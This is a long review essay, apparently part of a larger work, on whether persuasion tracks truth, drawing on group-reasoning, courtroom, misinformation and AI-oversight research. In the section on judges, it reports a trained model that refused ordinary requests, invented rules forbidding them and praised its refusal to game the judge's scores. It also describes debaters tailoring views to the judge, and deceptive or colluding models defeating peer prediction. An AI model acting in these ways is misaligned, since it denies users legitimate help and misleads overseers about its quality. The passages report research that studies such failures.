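Group members who have the correct answer might persuade the others only because they sound confident. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested this in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* by giving people printed arguments that didn't show how confident the writer was. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who had answered such problems wrongly changed to the right answer in 18 of 40 cases after reading another student's argument for it.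 Students who had answered correctly never changed their minds in the 35 cases where they read an argument for the wrong answer.

That comparison favours truth, because the students who resisted had already solved the problem. The researchers also ran a fairer test with a different puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say it's impossible to tell. Of 50 people who gave that answer and then read arguments for both answers, 21 switched to yes.

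The researchers then asked other people whether a married person was looking at another *married* person. The correct answer to this version is "impossible to tell", which people could reach without much thought. The same argument for "yes" was no longer valid, and it persuaded only one of 26 people. Readers must have been checking the argument's logic and not just its style. In a larger sample, people who were very confident in their wrong answer gave it up as often as people who were less confident.

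When students discussed the first version of the puzzle face to face, even more of those who heard the right answer accepted it. In 11 of 22 groups, at least one member had already solved the puzzle, and all 11 groups reached the right answer. In five of them, one person convinced everyone else. The researchers had excluded a twelfth group, which did not adopt its correct member's answer, because it made the defensible argument that a widower might count as neither married nor unmarried.

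The people who argued for wrong answers in these experiments had made the mistake themselves and weren't knowingly defending something false. The results therefore can't show how well listeners would resist a skilled speaker who picked the most convincing of many false demonstrations.

### When one correct member is not enough

Trouche and colleagues also tested 10-year-olds. On two arithmetic problems, groups with at least one correct member reached the right answer in 14 of 15 cases. On a third, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales, only 8 of 13 such groups did, and being right predicted the outcome no better than being confident. Trouche and colleagues suggest that some children understood the problem but found it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

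In an earlier experiment by Levin and Druyan (1993), discussion made children's answers to a physics problem worse. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation, which the children had probably never learned. So whether an answer can be demonstrated depends on the audience as well as the problem. Similarly, the groups that discussed AI debates about unfamiliar technologies had no way to demonstrate a historical fact to each other, and they became more confident without becoming more accurate.

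Even groups of adults may need a second correct member before they accept the right answer. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, compared how well groups of four and sets of four people working separately could discover a rule. The groups found correct rules about as often as the second-best individual, so they sometimes failed to benefit from their best member. They matched the best individual at rejecting implausible rules.

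Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, asked Argentine students whether the conclusions of short arguments followed logically. Discussion raised accuracy from 71% to 78% for arguments about ordinary facts and from 67% to 77% for arguments about abortion. They conclude that "truth wins" best describes the factual task, while majority opinion better describes the abortion task.

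Their figures support this contrast only weakly. When just one member of a group had been right about a factual argument, the group got it right 27% of the time. For arguments about abortion, such groups got it right in 7 of 17 cases. Because there were only two possible answers, many of these lone members had probably guessed and could not demonstrate why their answer was right. Discussion also made groups worse at spotting invalid arguments for conclusions their members opposed, and accuracy fell from 77% to 65%.

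Hearing other people's reasons helps more than seeing their answers. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the correct but counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested a version of the Delphi method, in which people revise their answers over several rounds. Groups easily went wrong when a question suggested one compelling but false answer, even if logic alone could settle it.

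### Biased speakers and demanding listeners

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain the success of groups with their *argumentative theory of reasoning*. They propose that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments, and that people are much stricter about other people's arguments than their own. According to them, a speaker looks for reasons on one side and stops at the first that seems good enough. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), they say that even in successful groups, people produce reasons in a "biased and lazy" way, and that these groups succeed because listeners evaluate the reasons more objectively. Mercier argues that discussion improves as disagreement grows, because people spend more of their time evaluating arguments.

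The most direct evidence comes from *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), by Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier. Participants solved logic problems and gave their reasons, then evaluated answers and reasons presented as other people's, one of which was actually their own. Of the participants who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when it was wrong.

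One objection is that listeners are biased too. In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, and each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Trouche and colleagues suggest that their puzzle avoided this bias because its solution is simple enough for people to understand suddenly, before they start looking for counterarguments. Few political arguments can be understood that quickly. The theory's claim about why reasoning evolved is also hard to test, but whether listeners are strict doesn't depend on it.

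A group whose members already agree may have nobody to evaluate its arguments strictly. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together residents of two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, to discuss climate policy, affirmative action and civil unions with people from their own city. The liberal groups generally became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, even in the views they gave anonymously. Psychologists call this shift *group polarization*. One explanation is that most arguments in a like-minded group favour the same side, so each member mainly hears new reasons for what they already believe. These questions have no known correct answers to check the groups against, but groups that start apart and move further apart can't all be getting closer to the truth.

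According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion helps most when people have common incentives but disagree about something. Common incentives may not be essential, though. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (2007), Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced discussion of Wason's task with auctions in which participants competed for money, and the participants learned as much as people in ordinary groups. But the researchers attribute this partly to feedback from the payoffs, which people don't get from arguing alone.

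### Partisan lawyers and neutral investigators

Courts depend on argument between people who do not share a goal. In an *adversarial* system, such as those of Britain and the United States, each side's lawyer gathers evidence and presents it to a fairly passive judge or jury. In an *inquisitorial* system, common in continental Europe, the judge does more of the investigating. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began running experiments to compare the two systems in the 1970s.

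In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had 104 law students act as lawyers in a case about whether a man acted in self-defence when he used a piece of glass to stab a friend who had knocked him to the floor. Some students were told to help their client and that their pay depended partly on the verdict. Others were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. All of them could buy facts at an increasing price, then chose which ones to pass on to the judge. The experimenters controlled what share of the facts favoured each side.

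| Share of discovered facts favouring one side | Share presented when both lawyers serve the court | When only that side's lawyer is partisan | When both lawyers are partisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

Opposed partisan lawyers gave a balanced picture when the evidence was balanced, but otherwise made the weaker case look stronger than it was, because they searched harder when they were losing. Facing another partisan, a lawyer with the weaker case bought about 27 facts on average, a quarter of them helpful, while one with the stronger case bought 17, three-quarters of them helpful. If each had presented only the helpful ones, the judge would have heard about seven facts for the weaker side and thirteen for the stronger, so roughly 35% would have favored the weaker side. Partisan lawyers did not give the judge more distinct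 facts in total.

Lind and colleagues see a possible benefit in this extra search. If the first facts that lawyers find are misleading by chance, the search corrects for that. But if those facts are representative, it hides the full strength of the better case. *Adversarial Decision Making* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model. In the model, a court that can't perfectly judge competing interpretations of the evidence favours the party whose interpretation is less likely.

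In a 1977 *Book Review* of Thibaut and Walker's research, Diamond and Zeisel doubt that real lawyers would behave like the students. A busy lawyer with a weak case might settle it and work on a more promising one. Diamond and Zeisel also object that the experiments exaggerated the difference between the systems, since lawyers in Europe too oppose each other, suggest evidence and question witnesses.

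Another experiment they review tested whether opposing presentations protect a judge from prejudice. The researchers first made some participants expect guilt by showing them similar cases in which the action was usually unlawful. All participants then heard 25 facts for each side, from either one presenter or two opposing ones. The expectation influenced their verdicts less when they heard two presenters. But the evidence was evenly balanced, so there was no right verdict, and the result shows resistance to bias rather than greater accuracy. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, notes that participants consistently preferred adversarial procedures whatever system their country used, but this preference is not evidence of accuracy either.

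In an experiment by Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000), the dispute had a right answer. Two parties claimed a stake, and one of them, called Mr. Wrong, knew a hidden fact that discredited his claim. In the inquisitorial version, a referee controlled the questioning. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled it, and the referee only listened and decided.

The inquisitorial procedure revealed the hidden fact more often and led to better decisions when only Mr. Wrong knew anything about it. When the other party, Mr. Right, had a clue about the fact, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures, because an opponent with a clue knows what to ask and has a strong reason to ask it. This result supports the condition in economic models of persuasion that rivals need similar access to the evidence.

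Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, examined the cases in which the decisive fact was never revealed. In their 2004 version, inquisitorial referees were more accurate in these cases than adversarial referees, contrary to a theoretical prediction. Adversarial referees were more inclined to split the stake equally.

Lawyers may also come to believe their own side. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of the psychology of legal conflict, argues that playing a partisan role distorts how people interpret evidence as well as how they present it. An opponent can still expose the resulting mistakes, but a lawyer who wrongly thinks a damaging fact is harmless may not investigate it further.

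### The market for ideas

Public debate has no judge who must hear both sides, and people can stop listening whenever they like. Defenders of free speech often compare public debate to a market in which the best ideas succeed. Goldman and Cox (1996) argue in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* that economic theory doesn't support this view. The theory's results about competitive markets concern how well those markets satisfy people's preferences, given what things cost. If readers care more about entertainment or reassurance than accuracy, publishers competing for them will supply more of those. Readers who want the truth often can't tell which publisher is providing it. The argument doesn't show that a regulated market would do better.

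*The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, is the largest study of how true and false stories compete. They followed stories that six fact-checking organizations had judged, through about 126,000 chains of sharing on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, each of which began with one post. False stories were 70% more likely to be shared than true ones, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread both kinds about equally, so people were responsible for the difference. False stories were also more novel, and people replied to them with more surprise and disgust.

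Fact-checkers mostly examine doubtful claims, so the true stories in the sample were not typical news. Vosoughi and colleagues found similar results in a second set of stories that fact-checkers had not covered, but those were also rumours. Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the data and found that true and false cascades of the same size had spread in almost the same way. False cascades were therefore longer and faster mostly because each person who saw a false story was more likely to pass it on.

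Sharing is also a poor measure of persuasion, since people pass on stories they find funny, outrageous or interesting. The study shows that sharing favoured false rumours on Twitter, but it did not measure how many readers believed them.

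## Testing for truth when there is no answer key

Almost every experiment that found that persuasion tracks truth used an answer key. A developer who has an answer key can usually train on it directly. Debate is most needed for tasks without one, and Kenton and colleagues give open-ended research, summaries of very long documents and trade-offs between values as examples.

Researchers have proposed several substitutes for an answer key. Each measures something that usually accompanies truth, so a persuader may be able to score well on it while being wrong.

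### Waiting for the answer or asking a panel

We can test some claims by waiting to see what happens. If a forecaster gives a bill a 70% chance of passing this year, anyone can score the forecast in January, and no argument can change the result by then. But this works only for claims that soon prove clearly true or false. Someone could predict next year's inflation well and still be wrong about what a carbon tax would do over thirty years. Predictions about a policy's effects can also be tested only if a government adopts the policy, and even then nobody observes what would have happened without it. A persuader could build a reputation on short-term forecasts and use it to support a long-term claim that nobody can check.

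A panel of experts can give an opinion now, but that opinion then stands in for the truth. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested a version in which forecasters try to predict other forecasters' answers. These forecasters were as accurate as forecasters scored on actual outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) proposes similar methods for long-range scenarios and for judging how insightful an explanation is.

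The method discourages a forecaster from reporting what only she knows. If she thinks a disaster has a 10% chance but expects the others to say 30%, she will score best by saying 30%. If a persuader has already convinced most of the panel of something false, the false answer earns the highest score.

### Checking answers against each other

People can often see that two answers conflict even when they can't check either one. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes using such conflicts to test models whose answers nobody can verify. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to forecasts in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong.

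They measure a conflict by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. If a model gives probability *p* to a claim and *q* to its denial, the measure is

−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

Probabilities of 50% and 60% add up to 110% and give a value of 0.01. Probabilities of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is also ten points from 100%, but they give about 0.06 because the measure penalizes errors near certainty more heavily.

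Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models on ten rules of this kind. Among forecasters that did at least as well as always saying 50%, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate. For some rules, including one about conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, while consistency on others gave little information about accuracy. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to be more consistent, the new forecasts did better on the rules used for the adjustment. They did no better on other rules and were no more accurate, so consistency stopped being a useful sign of accuracy once it was optimized for.

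A perfectly consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Someone who gives a false claim a 95% chance and its denial a 5% chance passes the consistency test as easily as someone who gives the reverse.

Similar methods look for truth in a model's internal activity. *Contrast-consistent search* looks for a pattern in that activity that gives a statement and its denial confident, opposite scores. A pattern that represents truth would do this, but so might one that represents political leaning, since the denial of a left-wing claim often sounds right-wing.

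In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried this and several related methods on statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. When the task was to identify the factually correct statements, nearly all the methods sorted them more by political leaning than by correctness. On mathematics problems, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions.

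### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

*Peer prediction* rewards an answer for making other participants' answers easier to predict. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts it to language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates the probability that one participant gave a particular answer. It then reads a second participant's answer and estimates again. The second participant's score is the natural logarithm of the new probability minus that of the old one. An answer that raises the estimate from 20% to 50% scores 0.92, and one that lowers it from 20% to 10% scores −0.69.

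The method relies on informed answers being more useful for predicting what others will say. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong, but someone who hasn't can't easily predict the right solution. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how the answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average reward. When these beliefs differ, nearly the same guarantee holds if the pool is large and varied.

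To test the method, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model was about a sixtieth of the Llama model's size. Peer prediction also worked better than asking a much larger model to judge the answers.

However, under the theorem, participants earn rewards for reporting what they believe. If several models have learned the same falsehood, they can all report it honestly and score well. The theorem also doesn't cover collusion, in which participants agree on a false answer. In the experiment, the researchers told only one of the four participants to deceive, so its lies usually competed with three honest answers.

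### Arguing for both sides

A researcher can also test a persuader directly by having them argue for a claim before one group of judges and against it before a similar group. If both arguments succeed equally often, their success is not evidence of whether the claim is true.

Suppose a speaker argues both sides of 100 claims. On 60 of them, judges accept each side 70% of the time. On the other 40, they accept one side 90% of the time and the opposite side 30%. These results could occur under very different facts about which sides are true.

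| How often the favoured side of the 40 uneven claims is true | Success rate for true sides | Success rate for false sides | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 78% | 54% | 1.44 |
| Half the time | 66% | 66% | 1 |
| Never | 54% | 78% | 0.69 |

The test puts an upper limit on how informative the verdicts can be. Even in the best case, learning that the speaker won raises the probability that its side is true only from 50% to 59%. If judges had accepted both sides of every claim equally often, the ratio would have been 1 whatever the facts were. The test can therefore show that verdicts are uninformative, but not that they are reliable.

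The comparison has to be made claim by claim, because the speaker's overall success rate could be 66% for both the claims and their denials even if 40 of the claims had large gaps that cancel out. Each claim also needs many judges. With 20 judges on each side, a gap of 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

A gap may arise because one side is true or because the judges share a bias. Asking similar people who have heard no arguments shows which side such people already favour. Recruiting judges with opposite starting views, as Rahman and colleagues did for claims about COVID-19, also helps. If both groups move toward the same side, their starting views can't fully explain the shift, though both may still share another bias, such as a preference for the simpler story.

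### Models debating questions of opinion

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* studies models arguing both sides of questions that may have no correct answer, including moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. The researchers asked four models each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

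All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own view. The researchers take this as support for the idea that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. But a model's view can be false, and the judge may have shared the debaters' views. When both sides wrote their arguments at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, even as the debaters changed. The researchers think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. Some positions may also be easier to defend. Without an answer key, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

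The researchers also had a GPT-5 model compare arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own view. It usually rated the arguments against the debater's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. They suggest that defending a position one rejects takes more effort and leads to more elaborate arguments. Whatever the cause, a developer who used argument quality as a substitute for truth would have favoured different arguments from one who used debate wins.

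A model's choice of side was also an unreliable guide to its opinion. When the researchers told models that the judge held the opposite view, the models often chose to defend that view instead of their own. They rarely defended a view they didn't hold when given no description of the judge.

For questions with no answer key, *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) measures only how much debaters disagree and change position. This can show that a debate changed a participant's view, but not that the new view is better.

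### When a stronger judge has the same weakness

Developers often check a trained model with a judge that played no part in its training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how this check can fail. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some scored immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. The researchers then used each small judge to train other models to follow users' instructions.

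With the judges that didn't reason, the trained models earned nearly perfect scores from the small judge while their gold-standard scores eventually fell, much as in earlier over-optimization experiments. With the reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the training hadn't succeeded as the scores suggested.

One of these models, based on Llama 3.1, had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that prohibited them and praise its own refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected. The gold-standard judge kept approving such answers even after the researchers added instructions aimed at the trick. On a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, the model also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

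The judges shared a flaw, so their agreement was weak evidence of quality. The small judges had learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When the researchers left out the reasoning, the trained models could no longer earn high gold-standard scores. None of these experiments included an opponent, who could have pointed out that the model hadn't done what the user asked.

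### Debate as a search for coherence

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) offers a theory of why debate might improve answers without outside feedback. The paper defines the *coherence* of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set. This equals the log-probability of the first answer, plus that of the second given the first, and so on. A set scores highly when its answers make each other likely.

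In their example, a model assigns a 30% probability to someone having mayonnaise with both burgers and fries. Otherwise, the person has mustard or another sauce with burgers, and ketchup or another sauce with fries, and each of the four combinations has a 17.5% probability. Mustard is a better guess than mayonnaise for burgers alone, at 35% against 30%. But mayonnaise with both is the most coherent answer when the two questions are considered together, even though it has a 70% chance of being wrong.

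In this account of debate, one copy of a model argues for a claim and another argues against it. Each repeatedly rewrites its argument in response to the other's latest version. This is a form of *Gibbs sampling*, a standard method that updates one variable at a time while holding the rest fixed. In the long run, each pair of arguments appears with probability proportional to 2^(βχ), where χ is the pair's coherence and a larger β favours coherent pairs more strongly.

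Qiu and colleagues therefore call debate an exact case of coherence optimization. But their version of debate has no judge and no reward for winning, so the result doesn't cover debaters trained to persuade. The process also produces two arguments that fit together but doesn't determine which side is right.

Beliefs can support each other and still be false. Someone who thinks that 91 is prime and that 7 × 13 is 93 holds two false beliefs that don't conflict. More arithmetic would soon expose the mistakes, but in history or economics, a false account can fit many more facts before one contradicts it.

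Qiu and colleagues reply that a pretrained model already encodes a great deal of knowledge, so most false theories would contradict it and score poorly. The method is therefore only as reliable as that knowledge. A mistake that is common in the training data and fits well with everything else there will score well on coherence. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether the available evidence is enough to single out the best set of beliefs.

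Their experiments give the theory some support. When a very small model read GPT-5's mathematics solutions one at a time, it gave higher probabilities to the deliberately deceptive ones than to the honest ones, but a coherence measure that compared solutions across about five related problems favoured the honest ones. In another test, optimizing for coherence raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but finding that round requires an answer key.

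### From mathematics to policy

Developers can also test a method on problems with known answers and hope that it works elsewhere. Canavan and colleagues tried a simple version of this with a detector of true statements trained only on claims about which of two numbers is larger. The detector ranked safe computer commands above malicious ones 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model and 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model. Without labelled examples, nobody would have known which result to expect. On a mixture of mathematics solutions and political value statements, all the methods they tested produced about equally confident scores for both.

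Debate doesn't transfer reliably even between tasks with known answers. It worked well when the story was hidden from judges but gave mixed results when they could see the whole question. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that judges were right 49.2% of the time after a standard debate, compared with 62.1% when the models worked together to find the source of their disagreement.

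The best evidence for training with debate comes from the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues. They call whether the results transfer to subjects without verifiable answers the most critical open question, and they expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to distinguish from sound ones in those subjects. They graded only final answers, so a solution with bad reasoning could count as correct. The judge and the debaters were also similar models, and a person overseeing a much more capable system might make different mistakes.

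The researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, but during training it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly. They suggest that solving them correctly was the easier way to win. That may not be true of a policy question, where a judge can't tell a correct answer from a plausible one.

The answer key also let the researchers check their design choices, such as the limit on the critic's length. A developer training a model to give policy advice would have only the rewards and the transcripts to judge by.

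Debate's success on mathematics and reading questions therefore justifies trusting it with only some parts of policy and research work. Debaters can expose a faulty calculation or find the decisive passage in a report that both have read, because the judge can check the disputed point. The experiments give much less reason to trust a verdict on whether a minimum wage would reduce employment, because that verdict depends on weighing many studies with different flaws. Psychologists similarly found that groups of people recognize a correct answer more readily when someone can demonstrate that it is correct.

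A closer test would use research questions that a few people can already answer, such as how a finished but unpublished experiment turned out. The debaters would have to argue from incomplete and conflicting evidence, as researchers do, but the experimenters could still score the verdicts.

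## Persuasion in moral and philosophical argument

Somebody can look up the result of an unpublished experiment, but not whether eating meat is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true at all. What it means for persuasion to track truth about value therefore depends on *metaethics*, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

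### What would make a moral conclusion true

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, persuasion tracks moral truth if it convinces people of true moral claims more often than false ones, just as with claims about history. Realism's great strength is explaining how a whole society can be wrong. Aristotle thought carefully about ethics and still defended slavery, and a realist can say he was mistaken even if everyone around him agreed with him.

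If everyone can make the same error, agreement doesn't guarantee that an argument is sound. Dale and Saad discuss one possible source of shared error in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped at least some human values in ways that give us no reason to trust them. If so, an argument that appeals to those values could persuade nearly everyone and still be wrong.

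Other theories define correctness by the agreement people would reach under ideal conditions. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce identified truth with the opinion on which all investigators would eventually agree. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), he contrasts scientific inquiry with clinging to one's opinions, imposing them by authority, and adopting whatever seems agreeable to reason. Only science lets opinion depend on something our thinking cannot change. Selecting arguments because people like them resembles adopting what seems agreeable, which Peirce compared to the development of taste. His theory suits physics better than ethics, where it is unclear what could serve as an experimental result.

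Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher, holds that a moral rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a suitable discussion. In such a discussion, anyone may speak and question any claim, nobody is coerced, and speakers say only what they believe. These conditions explain why consent obtained by threats or tricks does not justify a rule. A model trained to win approval violates the sincerity condition, as does a debater with an assigned side. A debate between such speakers might still supply material for a discussion that meets the conditions, but its verdict would have no authority of its own.

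Ideal-observer theories hold that an act is right if a certain imaginary judge would approve of it. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, this judge knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. A real listener is then roughly a proxy for the ideal observer, as a reward model is a proxy for the rater it imitates. Mild persuasion may move both the listener and the ideal observer in the same direction, but heavy optimization finds arguments that work only on the listener.

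Expressivists hold that calling an act wrong expresses disapproval of it rather than describing anything. Charles Stevenson, who developed an early version of this view in the 1930s and 1940s, pointed out that attitudes often rest on beliefs. Someone may oppose a vaccine because they believe it causes infertility, and may stop when they learn that it doesn't. Persuasion can track the truth about facts like these. Stevenson distinguished changing an attitude through beliefs from changing it directly, through emotive words or tone of voice. Simon Blackburn, a more recent expressivist, adds that we can call one of our own attitudes mistaken, meaning roughly that we would give it up if we were better informed, more imaginative or more consistent. Apart from the facts, then, asking whether persuasion favors moral truth amounts, for an expressivist, to asking whether people would approve of the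 way someone changed their minds.

Relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only relative to the standards of a person or society. A speaker can mislead listeners about what their standards imply, but can also change those standards. On the crudest version of relativism, "this is right" just means "I approve of this", so successful persuasion makes its conclusion true for the listener and can never lead them into error. A relativist who wants a more useful test of whether persuasion led to truth could judge the conclusion by the standards the listener held before the conversation.

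Under all these views, persuasion can count as flawed if it relies on false factual claims or on features that listeners themselves would call irrelevant. Experimenters can look for both without settling any metaethical dispute.

### The order of the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether experts resist such features. They asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects to rate ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. In the Switch case, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other case, someone either pushes a hiker (Push) or drops a person through a trapdoor (Drop) into the boxcar's path.

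People judged Switch more harshly when they had already rated one of the other cases. Its average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.2 on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The order of the cases also affected whether people gave both the same rating.

| Participants | Same rating when Switch came first | Same rating when Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw Push | 24% | 45% |
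| Everyone who saw Drop | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specializing in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The ethicists' larger shift could be due to chance, but nothing suggests expertise protected them. Philosophers who reported a stable opinion on the problem were no less affected by the order of the cases. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order affected their answers just as much.

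Wording had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people, and participants choose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, but 32% did when they were described in terms of people saved.

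The 77% of philosophers who already knew these problems shifted as much as the rest, though they should have learned little from the other case. This weakens the defence that seeing Push first gives people a reason to judge Switch differently, by drawing attention to something morally important about it.

It is less clear that order affects philosophers' general principles. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that it did. But in the later study, order made almost no difference to whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them.

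These experiments show that a speaker could win more agreement for any conclusion by choosing the order and wording of examples, although nobody in the experiments was arguing for one. Picking the most persuasive of many drafts would select for these effects even if nobody knew about them.

### Arguments for giving to charity

Another group of experiments measured whether philosophical arguments change what people do. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) compared arguments for donating with a story about a child helped by donations. Stories increased donations in this line of research, but the team's own arguments did not. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspected that the arguments failed only because they were badly written, so they offered a $1,000 prize for one that worked, with half going to charity.

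The organizers received about 100 entries and tested 20 of them on about 2,500 people. They then tested the five most successful on a new group of readers, along with a control text from a school science book. According to Schwitzgebel, readers had a one-in-ten chance of receiving $10 and decided in advance how much of it they would give away. The average was $2.58 after the science text and between $3.32 and $3.98 after the five arguments. Because these readers were new, luck in the first round could not explain the higher averages.

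The philosophers Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer wrote the winning entry, though its lead over the other finalists could have been due to chance. They argued that $25 can prevent a child from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection. Most parents, they wrote, would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight, and a stranger's child must matter more than a thousandth as much as their own. Readers can check the cost of treatment, but they have to judge the moral premise about how much a stranger's child matters for themselves.

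*Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, by Schwitzgebel, Brodie and colleagues, reports a follow-up with 8,982 people and 90 arguments. The more effective arguments mentioned children, described what a donation would achieve or stressed that a small cost brings a large benefit. The last two are good reasons to give. Answering counterarguments was among the less effective features, although a careful reader should value it. The entrants who wrote the arguments chose these features themselves, often combining several, so each one's effect is hard to isolate.

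Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, varied the strength of the reason to donate. Average donations were about the same whether the appeal's figures showed that a charity's work was highly effective or that it barely helped. Donors seem to have responded to the presence of numbers without using them to judge the charity's effectiveness. Readers of the logic puzzle described earlier did much better, since nearly all of them rejected the same argument once it was no longer valid.

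An anonymous commenter objected that the contest's method was symmetric, since the same method could find the most effective argument for any action. Nobody wrote arguments for keeping the money, so the contest can't show whether the case for giving had an advantage. A test that included arguments for both choices would show this.

AI can also shift people's moral judgements without giving them better reasons. In the experiment on personal conflicts described earlier, people who talked to the affirming model ended up surer that they were in the right than those who talked to the other model, although both models had only the person's own account of the conflict.

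### Why philosophers rarely converge

If argument reliably led philosophers to the truth, they should agree more as the arguments accumulate. Chalmers (2014) argues in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* that they have not come to agree on the big questions, at least compared with mathematicians and natural scientists. In a 2009 survey of leading philosophy departments, only one of 30 questions had an answer that more than 80% of respondents accepted or leaned toward. That answer was that the external world is real and we can know about it. On the basic theory of right action, 26% favoured deontology (which emphasizes duties), 24% consequentialism (which judges acts by their results) and 18% virtue ethics. Moral realism had 56% support.

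Chalmers counts about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900 as clearly solved by 2014, and seven more as partly solved. By contrast, philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 introduction to philosophy.

The immediate cause of continuing disagreement in philosophy, according to Chalmers, is that philosophers can nearly always reject a premise without giving up much else. A mathematician who denies an axiom or a physicist who denies a well-replicated observation has to give up far more. Philosophical arguments therefore tend to produce more sophisticated versions of the old positions. Philosophers do converge on some negative conclusions, such as that knowledge is not simply justified true belief, because a single counterexample can establish them.

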